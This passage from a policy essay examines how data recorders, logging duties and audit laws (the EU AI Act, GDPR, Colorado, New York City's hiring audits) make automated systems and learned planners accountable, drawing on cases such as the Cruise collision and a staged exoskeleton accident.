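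The draft has a field for "robot decision code and reason", but that field is optional, and so are the sensor and motor fields. A robot could therefore comply with the draft while recording almost nothing an investigator could use. The draft also has no field for the options a robot rejected.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested a recorder in a staged accident. A volunteer playing Paul, a warehouse worker, wore a powered suit that helps with lifting. Paul scuffled with a colleague, Mike, who fell. Later, while Paul was working alone, a box fell on him. Two volunteer investigators who did not know the script interviewed everyone and read the recorder's data.

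The investigators identified the cause of the second accident with high confidence. Every reading had dropped to zero when Paul fell, which meant the suit had lost power. They could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The data showed no arm movement at the time, but a fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing signals from the muscle sensors. The recorder also took readings only once a second, and a shove can take less time than that. They recommended an alarm for failed muscle sensors and a suit that does not lock when it loses power.

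### Recorders in automated vehicles

When a car drives itself, investigators may have no driver to interview after a collision. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an industry standard, notes that the driving system may hold the only first-hand record of what happened.

Regulators distinguish two kinds of vehicle recorder. An event data recorder stores measurements such as speed and braking around a crash. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) covers these recorders in light vehicles and excludes sound and video. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) also records what the automated system was doing. According to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, this includes whether the system or a person was in control, which helps to determine who is liable.

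UN Regulation 157 already requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) in cars with automated lane keeping. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and the version in force dates from March 2026. UN News (2026) reported in June that a broader UN regulation would require a DSSAD, an audited safety management system and continuous monitoring of how vehicles perform on the road. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force as of early December 2026.

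GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes two types of data. The system logs the time of events such as switching on, leaving the conditions it was built for, or falling back to a safe stop. Around a collision or another trigger, it also stores a continuous record of vehicle movements and sensor information. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a working group agreed in April 2026 to require camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

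It is difficult to choose which events should trigger a recorder to save data. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the industry associations OICA and CLEPA argue that sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger for lorries if the recorder has to keep the data for months. But a recorder triggered only by collisions would not capture near misses, which are more common and can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt.

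For the delivery van, such a recorder would probably capture the images, the van's movements and the crash. The guidance summary does not mention rejected plans or their scores, so investigators might learn what the van did but not whether its planner had evaluated waiting. Regulators could address this by requiring planners to store their highest-scoring alternatives whenever a trigger occurs.

### The Cruise collision

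On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and lost track of her position, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

The car's cameras had recorded the dragging, and many Cruise employees knew about it before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate those meetings. The firm reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the full video rather than describe the dragging, but that connection problems interfered and nobody told the regulators about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal road safety agency. California suspended the company's driverless permits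 on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000, and admitted that it had submitted a false report.

Better recording equipment would not have changed any of this, because the regulators depended on the company to choose what to show and explain. They would have been better off with a right to the complete recording by a fixed deadline, and the means to read it themselves. The UN guidance partly provides for this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, and IGARR's *United Nations new regulation for emergency lane keeping system* (2025) reports a recommendation that manufacturers deliver it promptly to bodies with authority under national law. "Promptly" leaves companies room to delay, so national legislators should set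 a deadline in hours or days.

### When an audit finding should lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose timing checks according to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors might review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and review a new release or a serious incident when it happens. Automated monitoring would cover settings and behaviour that can change at any time. They also propose that a finding should lapse when its assumptions fail, so a significant change to the model version, safety settings or form of deployment would trigger a review.

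The difficulty is deciding which changes are significant. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on this for AI, and warn auditors against overreacting. A corrected spelling mistake in a menu should not void a safety finding. The auditor and developer can avoid many disputes by listing the triggers in the audit report, for example:

| Trigger | Findings to suspend | What to do |
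|---|---|---|
| New model version | All findings on the model's behaviour | Repeat the earlier tests, including known failures |
| New sensor, filter or safety limit | Findings on the system as a whole | Test the complete system with the new part |
| New city, group of users or purpose | Error rates and comparisons between groups | Test on local cases |
| Drift beyond a limit set in the audit | Error rates for the affected cases | Check a fresh sample with known outcomes |
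| Serious incident, or a sudden rise in human overrides | Findings on that type of decision | Investigate the logs, then run targeted tests |

If the van's operator added the speed cap after the audit, any finding that the van overtakes safely should have lapsed as soon as the cap was in place, even though the planner had not changed.

Auditors should compare each new version with the one they audited, not with its immediate predecessor. Suppose a rule requires a new audit when an update lowers accuracy by at least one percentage point. A developer could release 20 updates that each lower it by 0.2 points, and accuracy would fall by four points without triggering a new audit.

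### Cost, storage and surveillance

Companies object that this recording is expensive. CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that keeping non-essential data would needlessly raise the cost of cloud storage.

The size of a planner's log depends on what it keeps. If a planner makes ten decisions a second, considers 300 plans each time, and represents each plan as 17 four-byte numbers, storing every plan takes about 734 megabytes an hour. Storing only the ten best takes about 24 megabytes, and investigators can regenerate most of the others from the seed, the observation and the archived model. Camera images take far more space, but a vehicle can overwrite them continuously and save only the period around a trigger. The storage required is therefore a good reason to select data carefully,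 but not to leave out the plans.

Surveillance is a harder problem. A robot's recorder can store sound and pictures from inside someone's home, and an agent's log may contain private emails. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, removing or encrypting sensitive details, and storing hashes in place of some content. They admit they have not worked out how to reconcile detailed records with data protection law, or which of these measures would leave enough evidence for an audit. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* listed privacy as an open question nine years earlier.

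Logs pose a particular risk to workers. Paul's suit recorded his arm movements to explain accidents, but investigators also used the data to examine whether he had pushed a colleague. An employer could use the same data to measure how fast he lifts boxes. Deployers can reduce this risk by encrypting the log, allowing only investigators to open it and only after a defined event, and deleting routine entries after a short period. For decisions that people can appeal, such as benefit refusals, the deployer has to keep the relevant entries at least until the appeal deadline has passed.

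Records of human overrides need similar protection. If an agency ranks its caseworkers by how often they override the model, they will soon stop doing so, and the agency will lose both a safeguard and an early sign that the model is failing. Auditors can usually learn what they need from office-wide override rates, and should have to give a specific reason before they see a caseworker's name.

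## What the law requires and how required audits have worked

A deployer can keep excellent logs and still refuse to share them. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to make good practice a legal duty, and their laws differ mainly in what a company or agency must produce.

| What the law requires | Examples | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Technical files in the EU; developers' statements of limits and risks in Colorado | Regulators in the EU, deployers in Colorado |
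| Logs | Automatic records of events in the EU | The developer and deployer, and regulators on request |
| Notices | Statements in Colorado, California and New York City that an automated tool is in use | The people the tool assesses |
| Reasons | Explanations of individual decisions in the EU | The person affected |
| Independent audit | Yearly audits of hiring tools in New York City and of the largest online platforms in the EU | The public, at least in summary |

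A company can meet most of these duties without any outsider checking what it writes. Audits are the exception, so it matters how well they have worked.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These systems include safety components in transport and software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*.

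The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text with the latest changes marked. The duties that matter most for audits are:

- **Documentation.** Before selling a system, the developer must write a technical file covering its general logic, what it is designed to optimise, the main design choices, the data and the tests.
- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically, and the developer and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.
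- **Information for deployers.** The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight.
- **Monitoring after sale.** The developer must collect data on how the system performs in use, and report serious incidents to the authorities.
- **Explanation.** A person whom a decision significantly harms can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

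A six-month retention period can end before someone appeals. The agency could lawfully have deleted the log by the time the woman appealed, eight months after losing her housing benefit, unless another law required it to keep the records longer.

Regulators can demand the documents and training data, and the source code if those are not enough. But for most stand-alone systems, nobody outside the company has to check that the product complies before it goes on sale. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the law may require an outside certifier only for stand-alone systems that are biometric, such as face recognition. Developers of other stand-alone systems, such as hiring or credit models, assess their own compliance.

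### A later start and some lighter duties

The July regulation also postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

| Type of system | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, credit or benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

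The European Union justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards, national authorities and certification arrangements were late. Companies would have had to comply before the requirements were clear. This is a fair reason to wait, but the delay also enlarges an exemption. A private company's system already on the market before the new date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling new copies of it. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. A developer who discovers a serious flaw in such a tool has a reason not to change the design, because a thorough repair might make the whole Act apply to it. Companies and regulators will probably also dispute whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change.

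The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the right to an explanation. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027, so probably no one can use the right before then.

The amendment lightened some duties. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The Commission no longer has to impose a standard template for monitoring plans, and will publish a voluntary one by September 2027. Different formats suit different products, but they will make it harder for auditors to compare developers' plans.

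Measuring whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group requires knowing who belongs to it, and European privacy law generally restricts the use of such data. The amended Act should help auditors by letting developers and deployers use sensitive data to find and correct bias when no other data will do. Other parties may not have access to the data, so an outside auditor may have to send tests to the company and receive only the results, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

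### What counts as meaningful information

Until the AI Act's duties apply, people in the EU must rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading ruling on what that phrase means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

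A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found she could not afford it. When she asked for the reasons, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

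An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had told CK too little, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. A second court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check that the formula was genuine.

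The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise form that she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

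The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal such a secret, but the court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. A credit agency therefore cannot withhold its model from the judges the way the Dutch state did with SyRI.

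The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. But the court did not give CK the list of other people's scores, so she would have to trust the agency's account or persuade a regulator to examine it. The agency could also leave out the factor she would most want to challenge, as a bank could when choosing among counterfactual explanations.

This part of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rule would probably not apply if a caseworker really considers the evidence and treats the score as one factor among several.

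### Colorado, California and Illinois

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about individuals in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when an automated system's output is more than a trivial factor in such a decision and affects the result.

Suppose a landlord refuses a tenant after screening software gives her a low score. The software's developer must already have told the landlord about the product's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data. The landlord must have displayed a notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days of the refusal, the landlord must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and tell the tenant how to request more information, including the software's name and version and the types and sources of the data. The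 tenant can also have errors in her data corrected and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, but the landlord has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The law defines human review unusually well. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the system, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than default to the output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind the score. But the law does not expressly entitle the tenant to those factors, so she may learn which data the software used and still not know what counted against her. The state's attorney general must issue rules on these disclosures by 1 January 2027, which could close this gap.

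The law requires developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years, which is far better for appeals than the EU's six months. However, it exempts fraud-prevention activities and many health care decisions. Software like Amsterdam's Smart Check, which selected benefit applications for investigation, might not be covered.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company that breaks them usually gets 60 days to fix the problem before the state can sue, unless it broke them knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position. Existing staff can help, but this is very little money for a law that covers most major decisions about people's lives.

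The law replaces a broader 2024 law that would have required deployers to carry out impact assessments. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general promised not to enforce the old law over the summer, after a federal lawsuit challenged it. A Trump administration executive order against state AI laws added to the uncertainty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) said in May that the new law would take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delayed it.

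California's privacy agency set the same date for businesses that already use automated technology in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and credit. These businesses must notify people beforehand, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how the technology worked and how the business used its output. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can therefore avoid them by having each case properly considered by someone with the knowledge and authority to change the result. Colorado's law would still apply if the technology's output influenced that person.

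Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants and workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and has banned uses that discriminate. None of these three measures requires an independent audit of how a system decides.

### New York City's hiring audits

In July 2023, New York City began requiring bias audits of software used in hiring and promotion. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, employers must have each tool audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. They must also tell candidates how to request a different selection process, though the city's rules do not require employers to provide one.

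The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of them:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group / selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, so the tool looks fair. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are selected at a quarter of the men's rate.

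The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under other laws against discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the usual rule-of-thumb minimum in the United States.

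In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. According to DLA Piper, the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one breach, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same material. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the department.

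### Why so few audits appeared

The figure of 18 in 391 has several possible explanations, each needing a different remedy, though people often cite it as proof that employers ignored the law.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool's output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer who gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and a CV 20% does not have to commission an audit. *Null Compliance* calls the required audits "disparate impact" audits because they measure only one type of bias, and only by race and gender. They would not have revealed a pattern of rejecting people with bipolar disorder, such as Kyle Behm.

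Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them and do not have to disclose their decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool, has concluded that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law. This discretion could also explain the good scores, because an employer who receives a bad result can stop using the tool or decide that the law never applied to it. The published audits are therefore poor evidence that hiring software in general is fair.

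Weak enforcement is a separate problem. As DLA Piper describes it, the city's review concerned companies that had published an audit, so it only needed to compare what they had published with the rules, without working out who was covered. If all 17 possible breaches are real, the department caught about one in 17. DLA Piper reports that the department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including sending complaints to the right place and asking employers to demonstrate their tools. It can already seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

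Better enforcement would do little about the employers who have published nothing, since the department would first have to discover what software they use. Requiring employers to register every hiring tool, and to give a short reason for any exemption they claim, would be more useful. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for developers who conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. They must document the assessment, register the system in a public database and give the authorities the assessment on request. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty. New York could adopt this approach without widening the law.

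### Who chooses and pays the auditor

New York's rules bar auditors who helped develop, sell or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the seller. But the employer or the seller still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad results risks losing next year's work.

Financial auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000, the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but the Act bars auditors from selling them many other services, requires the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

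The EU has borrowed some of these ideas for the yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines, whose ranking algorithms are learned decision systems. An auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. These audits and the platforms' own risk assessments are now the EU's starting point for examining AI systems built into the platforms.

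An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests going further. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change the system for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other staff repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were far less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

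Pollution is easier to measure than bias, so the result may not fully apply to hiring tools. But a city could assign auditors to these tools in the same way, fund them with a levy on employers, and repeat a sample of their calculations each year. These steps would help only with auditors who distort their results. An honest auditor who calculates the prescribed ratio correctly will still miss the gap among the top 20 applicants.

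### The case that the duties cost too much

Companies object that these laws are expensive and sometimes impossible to follow. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5% to 9% of the system's price. The European Union has since conceded that the burden is heavier than expected, partly because the missing standards left companies to guess what would satisfy the rules.

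The fixed cost of an audit weighs most on small organisations. If an audit costs $50,000, that is 50 cents per applicant for a tool that screens 100,000 applicants a year, but $250 per applicant for an employer with 200. New York lets several employers share an audit based on their combined data, which makes it affordable, but the combined figures can hide a problem at one employer. A sensible rule would let small employers share an audit and require a separate one from any employer with enough applicants to give a reliable result.

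Companies that sell a product in several sectors also complain about answering the same questions for different regulators. The amended AI Act lets these companies combine assessments and waives duties that another EU law already covers equally well. This seems a better way to reduce costs than exempting whole groups of systems, because the checks still take place.

A company that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model may be unable to document how that model was trained, however much it spends. Under the amended Act, if a company turns another developer's system into a high-risk one, the original developer must supply documents, information about known failures, and access for testing. But the original developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that does so anyway must comply without that help,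 and so has good reason to choose a different supplier.

### Which duties reach learned planners

Most of these laws assume a system that takes in facts about a person and produces one result. Whether they reach a learned planner depends largely on where someone uses it:

| Learned planner | Main EU rules | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance dispatcher | AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027 | A record of the plans it rejected |
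| Traffic controller with a safety role | AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027 | Any right for residents to an explanation, because the Act excludes this category |
| Warehouse robot with a learned safety component | Machinery law, with new AI requirements due by August 2028 | The requirements themselves, which the Commission still has to write |
| Self-driving car | Vehicle approval and data-recording rules | Direct application of most of the AI Act |
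| Language-model agent that assesses loan applications | AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027; GDPR if no person really decides | Reasons for the earlier steps that shaped the decision |

The duty to document what a system is designed to optimise should cover a planner's reward function and its weights. The logging requirement is less suited to planners, because the AI Act requires records of events that help to identify risks but does not expressly require records of the candidate plans or their scores.

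Colorado's law covers only systems that process personal data to help decide something about an individual, so it would not cover a delivery van's planner. It would cover an agent that manages benefit claims, but perhaps only in part. For example, the agent might request a document in March, send no reminder in April and stop a claimant's payments in May because the document never arrived. The May decision would clearly trigger the duty to explain. The choice not to send a reminder may have mattered more, but the agency could describe it as routine workflow management, which the law exempts unless it materially influences eligibility. An impact ratio would likewise show how many claimants in each group lost their payments, but not that the agent had followed up on missing documents more often for some groups than for others.

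The European Union now requires certifiers to state which technologies they are competent to assess, with separate codes for systems based on search and optimisation, systems that learn from their environment, and new technologies such as agents. A planner that searches with a learned world model could need a certifier qualified under more than one code. The codes will have little effect on planners used for loans or ambulance dispatch, because developers assess those systems themselves.

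Agents from the largest AI companies may face closer scrutiny because the EU's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order the company to give access to a system, explain it and preserve data. It can also inspect premises, appoint independent auditors and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. These powers would let it demand an agent's rejected plans and intermediate steps, but only if the agent recorded them. The AI Office could make these powers much more useful by telling developers now which planning records it expects them to keep.
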